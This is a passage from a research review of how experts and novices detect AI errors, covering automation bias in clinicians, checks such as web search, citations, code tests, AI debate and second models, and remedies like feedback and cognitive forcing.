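| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

Professors were the most willing to overrule the AI, but they were wrong more than half the time when they did. They were right more often than junior residents who overruled it, but no more often than senior residents. The AI was correct in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

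*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar problem among doctors looking for disease in the gullet. In 16 percent of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. Non-experts were more likely to use a correct suggestion to fix a mistake. The statistical evidence for both differences was modest (*p* = 0.042).

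Experts who reject correct answers can therefore lose some of what they gain by catching errors. As the AI improves, a larger share of their rejections will be mistakes, as in the engineering student's case.

### Doctors using language models

Wrong advice from a chatbot also misleads doctors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

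Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent in the group where half the recommendations contained errors. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for first-choice diagnosis.

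These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the cases in the second group had unaltered recommendations. If physicians did as well on those as the first group did overall, their accuracy on the three altered cases was about 62 percent on both measures (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7 for first-choice diagnosis). With the adjusted differences, the estimate is between 54 and 57 percent. So they still got more than half of these cases right despite the wrong advice, although some may have done so because they didn't read it.

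The trial had no group of laypeople or medical students, so it can't show how much medical knowledge protected the physicians. It also had no group working without recommendations, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Sánchez adds that the trial doesn't show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared how a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert looked for factual errors in 70 answers about medicines from ChatGPT and 70 from physicians.

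| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers flagged as containing errors | Physicians' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert flagged the most answers, but the beginner flagged more of ChatGPT's than the advanced evaluator did, and the three often disagreed about which answers contained errors. Without an independent answer key, we can't tell whether the expert caught real errors that the others missed or was just stricter. Strictness is more plausible because the expert also flagged more of the physicians' answers than the others did. There was apparently only one evaluator at each level, so personal differences could explain the whole pattern. All three still preferred the physicians' answers almost every time, so even the beginner could tell the better source from the worse one.

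Medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that doctors will recognise advice that is better than their own. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. One would expect this result if doctors judged GPT-4's suggestions by comparing them with their own, like the grader in the model who can't recognise people who know more than she does. Goh and colleagues also suggest poor prompting and attachment to a first impression as explanations, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

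Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped doctors more with images because its output there is easier to check. When a program marks part of a scan, the doctor can look there and check it quickly. Checking a fluent diagnosis of a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making one. Both tasks require medical knowledge, but the AI's diagnosis does little to reduce how much the doctor needs. Sánchez notes that nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

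### What experts think to check

Scientists should have all the subject knowledge they need to judge answers about their own papers. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote twelve questions about three papers they had authored, and a language model answered them from the papers' text. The participants first criticised the answers in their own way, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

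Without the list, all ten found answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found answers that missed its main point. Some of these errors would be hard for an outsider to see. One scientist asked how a type of optical component is made and got a description of its properties and uses. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the scientist said. Another asked about a safety system's benefits in "nominal operation". The model's answer did not account for the fact that the system works only in a crash, which is not nominal operation.

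Only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another happened to notice a false citation because it got their own name wrong. With the list, many more found invented details such as authors, dates and page numbers. The results table counts eight more scientists who did, although the text names only five.

Checking whether a journal article exists takes no knowledge of aeroacoustics. The scientists missed the invented citations because they did not check them, so the monitoring view explains this failure better than the double curse does. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know that language models often invent citations, and that checking citations was tedious in a limited session. Knowing what to check therefore depends partly on knowing how AI goes wrong, which is outside the scientists' field.

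Their study also offers a little evidence about people who know AI but not the subject. While developing the list, a language-model specialist and the subject experts separately labelled the problems in another set of answers, working from the experts' written comments. They had 20 labels in common, while 14 came only from the specialist and 15 only from the experts. The specialist noted that an answer about testing a set of microphones lacked crucial information. The expert also saw that it got the history of the tests wrong.

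Everyone used the list second, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers again. There was no group of novices to compare with the scientists. The model was small enough for research institutions to run on their own computers, and much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026. Stronger models may invent fewer citations, which would make checking for them less useful, but experts would still have to learn what mistakes the new models make.

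Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a more favourable side of expertise in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They suggest that a novice reading an AI's medical answer might attend to its tone or length, while a clinician would ask whether it recognises an emergency and is appropriately cautious. This example is an illustration, not a finding, and the paper comes from a company that builds evaluation systems based on expert judgment. Still, the example is consistent with what the scientists did, since they also tested the substance of the answers closely before anyone gave them a list.

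### Errors that consist of silence

The scientists were good at noticing omissions, which people usually find hard. They had written the papers, so they knew in advance what a complete answer would contain. Most experts reviewing AI output don't have this advantage. For example, a radiologist knows what cancer looks like but doesn't know in advance whether a particular image shows it.

Sánchez reports an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. They had the knowledge to see these cancers, since they had found most of them unaided, but the missing mark seems to have reassured them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in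 ordinary screening is unknown.

*EduPanel* (2026) found a smaller difference of the same kind outside medicine. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 51 percent of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40 percent of the false negatives, where it missed something that was there. Overall, they caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

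If 10 percent of an AI's ratings were wrong, an expert with these rates would reduce the error rate among the ratings she accepted to about 6.5 percent, compared with 9 percent for the novice in the earlier calculation. She would still accept most of the wrong ratings.

The experts changed their ratings in 21 percent of instances where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. A low rate is good when the AI is wrong, because an expert who sees its mistake has no reason to change a correct rating, but it would be a missed opportunity if the expert was wrong and the AI was right.

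### Knowing when one is out of one's depth

Experts may know their subject well and still not know how much an AI tool is helping them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The participants were programmers who had worked on their large public software projects for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

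They expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and after the experiment they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent longer. The researchers also paid specialists for accurate forecasts, and these were further off. Machine learning specialists predicted savings of 38 percent, and economics specialists predicted 39 percent.

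The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. They could evidently judge code and task difficulty much better than they could judge how the tool affected their own speed.

The feedback they get may explain this. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert intuition is reliable only where there are regular patterns and people have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. A programmer finds out when code fails, but never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. Sánchez describes a similar gap for doctors. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently.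 The program missed two-thirds of cases, but doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't work out its overall accuracy.

METR's trial did not include novices, so it doesn't show that experts misjudge AI's effect more than other people do. The programmers in the trial knew their projects unusually well, and they slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. The researchers thought AI might save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

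A second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, suggested that AI saved programmers time rather than adding to it. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4 percent less for 47 new ones, though the plausible range for each group extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because people who relied most on AI declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without it. It thinks the true saving was probably larger. If the estimate of 18 percent is close, programmers who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI was saving them 20 percent of their time could have become right simply by keeping that belief, without getting better at judging how much time AI saved them.

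## Which outside checks work for people who do not know the subject?

A novice who cannot judge an answer may still be able to compare it with something else, such as a search result, the page it cites or another assistant's reply. If these outside checks work, the double curse matters less in practice.

### Searching the web

The standard advice for anyone who doubts a claim is to look it up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice on popular news articles in five experiments with Americans (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They encouraged people to search online before deciding whether an article was true, and compared their verdicts with those of people who had not searched, or with the same people's earlier verdicts. The correct verdict was the most common rating among six professional fact-checkers.

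| Experiment | Change in "true" ratings, false or misleading articles | Change in "true" ratings, true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. Same people, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, searching required | +10.7 | +15 |

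Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. It usually made them more likely to believe true ones too, although the rises of 2.1 and 3.0 points could be chance, so part of the effect is a general tendency to believe articles. In the experiments that tested the same people twice, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, which suggests that searching left people slightly worse at telling them apart. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

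In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe the articles as people who had not searched. Aslett and colleagues did not control which results people got, so this comparison is only suggestive.

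People's results depended heavily on the words they typed. When they pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63 percent returned at least one unreliable site, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none. To search well, a person had to notice that "engineered" was the suspicious word, which is easier for someone who knows how reputable sources write about food shortages.

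A novice who pastes an assistant's sentence into a search engine could be misled if other sites repeat the mistake. But publishers promote few AI errors, so checking an assistant's drug dose this way is probably safer than checking a new hoax. In the study *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it. They seem to have doubted the videos from the start, which may have affected what they searched for.

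Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites on social and political issues. Features that are easy to fake, such as an official look, often misled the historians and students. The fact-checkers tended to leave an unfamiliar site and open new tabs to find out what others said about it. They also looked over a whole page of search results before clicking on any. They were using knowledge about sources and search engines that the historians had not gained from their doctorates. A person can have this knowledge without knowing a website's subject.

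### Reading an explanation or the evidence

Someone who asks an assistant to check a claim gets an explanation instead of a list of pages to read. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with passages from Wikipedia. Its 80 participants each saw 20 claims that volunteers had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

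| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's single explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74 percent of the claims correctly with the explanation, 73 percent with the passages, and 59 percent with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than those who had no help, and adding the passages did not reliably prevent this.

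If *a* is the share of explanations that are right, these rates favour the explanation over the passages when

0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) > 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*),

which works out at *a* > 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, and a better assistant would increase the explanation's lead. People would still be bad at noticing when the explanation was wrong, though, and a check is supposed to reveal exactly that. An assistant's explanation of its own verdict is hardly an outside check at all.

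Some people rejected wrong explanations without knowing the subject. About 41 percent of the correct rejections came from readers who noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, which takes only careful reading. For example, ChatGPT said a claim about where a man died and where he was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it.

Readers had to do more work to use the passages. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for about four-fifths of the claims, but people sometimes misread it. Si and colleagues had also chosen Wikipedia as the source and found the passages themselves, so readers did not have to pick search terms or decide which sites to trust, the steps at which Aslett and colleagues' participants went wrong.

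### Opening the cited sources

Many assistants now cite sources, which saves the user a search, but people seldom open them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 percent of visits. However, they counted only clicks on the first three sources, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking.

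People don't click on references much more when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references to them. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12 percent of them. With so few students, the exact rate is unreliable.

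*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence on whether opening sources helps. In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong without help. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Half of the answers included three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Most participants (189) never opened a link.

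| Questions on which the AI was wrong | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No links offered | 19.5% |
| Links offered but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% |

People chose for themselves whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful. The researchers randomly decided which answers had links, so the effect of offering links is more certain than the effect of opening them. Offering links raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and about 4 points when it was right. It also made people more confident in their own answers, even when the AI was wrong.

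People who opened a source still got 63 percent of these questions wrong. They may have skimmed the page or missed the relevant line. Some also overlooked errors they could have found without opening a source. For example, one AI answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves like this, compared with 83 percent of wrong answers with a consistent explanation.

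People checked far more often in a medical experiment. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. The same screen had links and a Google search panel. The 48 participants who saw the answers without an uncertainty display said they had used a web search for about half of the questions and the links for about half.

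Even with links or search, participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers and rejected almost a fifth of the right ones. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right, which is what guessing would achieve. The study had no group without links or search, so we can't tell how much checking improved people's answers. The result suggests that subject knowledge still matters once someone opens the source, because a medical page may describe a slightly different condition or patient, and a novice may not realise that the difference matters.

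The number of citations is a poor guide to an answer's accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its answers, the second-highest rate of six models, but came fifth in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but came third. Citations can also be missing where people need them most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited nothing. Overviews were less likely to cite sources when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

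Part of the problem may be that links take people away from the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises research that found people often leave links unopened but can engage more with evidence within the answer, for example under a button. Putting evidence there makes checking easier, but the user still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

### Running tests on code

Running a program can expose mistakes that a novice would miss when reading the code. But a passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input.

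Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a program that identifies leap years, and it writes one that counts every year divisible by 4. She tries 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the program is right each time. But it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so testing ten random years has only about a 7 percent chance of exposing the fault. Someone who knows the calendar rule can expose it by testing 1900, even without knowing how to program.

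If a program fails on a share *e* of inputs, the chance that it passes all of *n* random tests is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. As a rule of thumb, a novice who sees all *n* tests pass can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. After 30 passes, the program could still be wrong on a tenth of its inputs. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the cases in which the novice will use the program.

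She also has to know what the right result is. She can check leap years against an old calendar. For a program that calculates income tax, she could enter her figures from past years and compare the results with the returns her accountant prepared, if the tax rules have not changed. This check relies on the accountant's knowledge instead of hers. If the assistant supplied the expected results, they would not be independent of the program.

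A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one because it means the program, the test or the expected result is wrong, even if a novice can't tell which.

### Hearing two advisers argue

In an AI debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who does not know the answer decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

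In several early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges in this set-up did better with debate than with one adviser, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.

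A judge who can't see the text under debate lacks information but still has the skill to understand it. If the question is why a character in a story left home, a debater can quote the sentence in which she explains her reasons, and any competent reader will understand it. But a novice who asks whether two heart drugs are safe together can have every relevant paper open and still be unable to tell which paper settles the question. Experiments with hidden texts show that debate can supply missing information, but not that it can make up for missing expertise.

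Carro and colleagues came closer to the novice's situation by recruiting 507 people without expertise in ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and hiding no text from them. Roughly half started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those with a single adviser.

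The improvement with debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people. With a group that small, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 percent, so it may be no better than guessing. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

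People's confidence after a debate was somewhat useful for telling which judgments were right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61 percent of judgments were right. About a quarter of the judgments were made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75 percent of those were right. When several people's judgments were combined by a vote that gave confident voters more weight, 65 percent of the results were right. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

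Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, which is what a chatbot user normally has. When the single adviser contradicted their initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent. The drop was largest, from 65.5 to 52.6 percent, among people whose views matched the scientific consensus.

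A user can get a rough version of a debate by asking one assistant to argue both sides, as Si and colleagues did. Hearing both sides raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent where the single explanation was right. At these rates, hearing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the assistant is right less than 60 percent of the time. Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong so often, though the method may still suit questions that an assistant gets wrong unusually often.

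In all these experiments, one of the two positions was right. A novice has no such guarantee, because she has to supply the alternatives herself or let the assistant choose them. If her grandmother should be taking a third drug that neither side mentions, even a perfect judge will pick a wrong drug.

### Asking a second model

Putting the same question to another assistant takes a few seconds and no subject knowledge. What agreement is worth depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the first answer is right, *r* the chance that the second model agrees with a right answer, and *s* the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. If the two agree, the answer is right with probability

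*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose *p* is 80 percent and *r* is 90 percent. If the second model repeats only a tenth of the first one's errors, agreement raises the chance that the answer is right to 97 percent. If it repeats half of them, the chance is 88 percent. If it repeats nine-tenths, *s* equals *r* and the chance stays at 80 percent. Goldman makes the same point about experts who all repeat one teacher's opinion. Two assistants can share errors because they learned from similar texts, or because both searched the web and found the same bad page.

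Asking the same model twice is probably the worst check, as GPT-5.1's repeated physics mistakes suggest. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

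Inconsistency was more useful to them. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla launched its first car, then changed it to 2006. The participant checked the details over three more exchanges and reached the right answer.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest how much variety matters. They told the judges to hold true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it in panels of seven. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during the discussion when the panels mixed five models. In panels made up of copies of one model, it went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

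| Judges outnumbered after the debate | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the right answer | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Adopted the right answer | 8.6% | 27.8% |

Discussion among the copies was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds to play, so the variety of models may not be the only cause of the difference. Panels of seven judges were not reliably more accurate than panels of three.

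Comparing two models' answers can expose errors that a novice would miss. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, its answers will differ on the other half. By comparison, the statistics learners reported only about 15 percent of their chatbot's errors. But if the second model matches 90 percent of the first one's right answers, the comparison will also flag the other 10 percent as possible errors. Measuring these two rates for a particular subject requires an answer key, so an expert has to do it.

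When two assistants disagree about which drugs her grandmother must avoid, the granddaughter learns that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. She can't tell which by comparing them, but she can now ask the pharmacist a specific question.

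## Can self-monitoring be restored without teaching the subject?

The granddaughter will ring the pharmacist only if she realises that the assistant's answer might be wrong. Several research groups have tried to make people better at noticing when an answer might be wrong without teaching them the subject, using feedback, reflection questions, explanations of how the AI works, and plain warnings. A good remedy should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because only lowering their trust in the assistant can leave them worse off.

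### Trusting less and judging better

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 items. When users reject its answer, they work out the item themselves and get it right 40 percent of the time, occasionally by returning to the answer they rejected. At first they accept 95 percent of the assistant's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. A warning cuts these rates to 75 and 60 percent. The last row of the table shows a different remedy, which helps users spot errors without changing how often they accept right answers.

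| Users | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Rejected items they then get right | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 76 | 16 | 8 | 3.2 | 79.2 |
| After the warning | 60 | 12 | 28 | 11.2 | 71.2 |
| After better error-spotting | 76 | 12 | 12 | 4.8 | 80.8 |

The warning reduces overreliance from 80 to 60 percent, so a researcher who measured nothing else would call it a success. But users lose 8 points, because they now reject 16 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. Each extra right answer they reject costs them 0.6 points on average, and each extra wrong one gains them 0.4. In general, if users get a share *s* of rejected items right, a remedy raises their score only when

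extra wrong answers rejected × *s* > extra right answers rejected × (1 − *s*).

The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well users tell right from wrong. It is 15 points both before and after the warning. If accepting and rejecting count as high and low confidence, the AUC is half of (1 + 0.15), or 0.575, in both cases. Better error-spotting widens the difference to 35 points and raises the AUC to 0.675. But these users still score less than one point higher than they would by accepting everything, because their own answers are so often wrong.

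### Showing people their own mistakes

Koch cites *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) on people who overrate themselves and reject good advice. In its experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages. After each answer, they saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. There were two rounds of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two in each round. Between the rounds, everyone answered four more questions. For about half of the participants, these served as a tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

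In the first round, 101 people overestimated their score. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people who estimated their score correctly. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice 27 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the accurate estimators. He and colleagues sorted people by the difference between their estimated and actual scores on the same six questions. Someone who turns down good advice gets a lower score, which makes her more likely to count as an overestimator, so these figures don't show that people rejected the advice because they had a high opinion of themselves.

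After the tutorial, people who had misjudged their score in the first round estimated it more accurately, and their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on their use of advice depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score.

| People who had the tutorial | Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had overestimated (50 people) | Final answers right | 46% | 51% |
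| | Took right advice when wrong | 24% | 36% |
| | Kept right answer against wrong advice | 29% | 52% |
| Had underestimated (37 people) | Final answers right | 73% | 55% |
| | Took right advice when wrong | 68% | 45% |
| | Kept right answer against wrong advice | 72% | 30% |

The gains among participants who had overestimated themselves did not meet He and colleagues' threshold for significance, but the losses among those who had underestimated themselves did. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI, or put them off using it by revealing the AI's mistakes.

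Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since many of these people may have had a lucky first round. Both groups moved towards 57 percent, the average for the whole experiment. Regression could also explain some of the improvement in self-estimates, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. A fairer test is to compare people who had the tutorial with people who did not, and in the second round they did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they chose between their own answer and the AI's.

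Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, gave people feedback on their confidence. In the last of three studies, 117 people predicted other people's incomes from short profiles, then saw an AI's prediction and its stated confidence before making a final decision. About half first did 20 practice predictions. After each one, they learned the true answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They also saw a chart of how well their confidence had matched their accuracy.

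People who had this feedback were better calibrated afterwards and rejected fewer of the AI's correct predictions, but they followed its wrong predictions about as often as people without feedback. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they were no more likely to end up with the right one. The feedback therefore didn't clearly improve their ability to tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

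Even the fall in underreliance is hard to interpret. The practice round showed people the true incomes in 20 cases, so it may have taught them something about the task. Their first predictions were right 78 percent of the time, more often than the other group's and slightly more often than the AI's (75 percent). People who have already reached the right answer will seldom reject an AI that agrees with them. Neither this remedy nor He and colleagues' tutorial cleanly tests whether self-monitoring can be restored without teaching the subject.

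The feedback improved people's knowledge of their own limits, but it also made them more likely to side with whichever party was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and more when it was confident in a wrong answer or hesitant about a correct one.

### Making people think first

An older approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions, in which people had to ask for the AI's advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's answers did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

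One researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people to abandon such demanding systems in everyday use, though professionals may tolerate them when the stakes are high. Overreliance can also fall either because people judge answers better or because they distrust AI in general, as the worked example showed.

Answering first also gives people who do not know the subject a poor answer to defend. In He and colleagues' study, all participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they got 57 percent of the questions right in the end. They would have got 67 percent right by always following the AI.

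Reflection questions ask people to look for weaknesses in their answer. In their second study, Ma and colleagues had 241 people predict incomes without AI help. Before rating their confidence, one group had to say which details of the profile pointed to the opposite answer and give the most likely reason they would be wrong. Another group could bet coins, worth a little real money, on each prediction. A third had the practice round with feedback, and a fourth had none of these.

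Reflection questions, feedback and betting all raised accuracy, but only the first two improved calibration. The reflection group reported more mental demand than any other group. The group without help had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet rated it as more appropriate than the reflection and feedback groups rated theirs. If this is typical, people who would benefit from reflection questions may see no reason to ask for them.

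Ma and colleagues had given these participants something to reflect on by showing them, before they started, how income varied with each detail in the profiles. Someone who knew none of this could still answer the questions, but her reasons would be guesses. The study measured people's judgment of their own predictions, so it also leaves open whether the questions would help them catch an AI's mistakes.

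Another way to make people think is to leave part of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with partial explanations of an AI's suggestions. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one. In both tasks, many people already know enough to check a suggestion once they can see the reasons for it.

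Prompts to reflect also do little for people who notice a problem and carry on anyway. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, watched 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT for science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, either precise or vague. Pupils who reported better metacognitive skills were better at telling the two kinds apart. But pupils still used 76 percent of the suggested questions they judged to be poor. In Tankelevitch and colleagues' terms, they were monitoring without exercising control. They had to copy the suggestions from paper, so using them saved no typing, though it did spare pupils from having to think of a better question.

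### Showing how the AI reasons

People can also learn something about their own reasoning from an explanation of an AI's. A loan officer may learn, for instance, that the AI relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new client. If she has never paid attention to this, she may start to doubt her judgment of new clients. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, using graphs of how each feature influenced the AI's predictions across cases.

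In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of apartments to within 10 percent. For each apartment, they chose whether to predict the price themselves or leave it to the AI, without seeing what it would predict. Only half of the agents saw the graphs.

| Estate agents | Without graphs | With graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own predictions right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
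| Actual share right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,000 | €184,000 |

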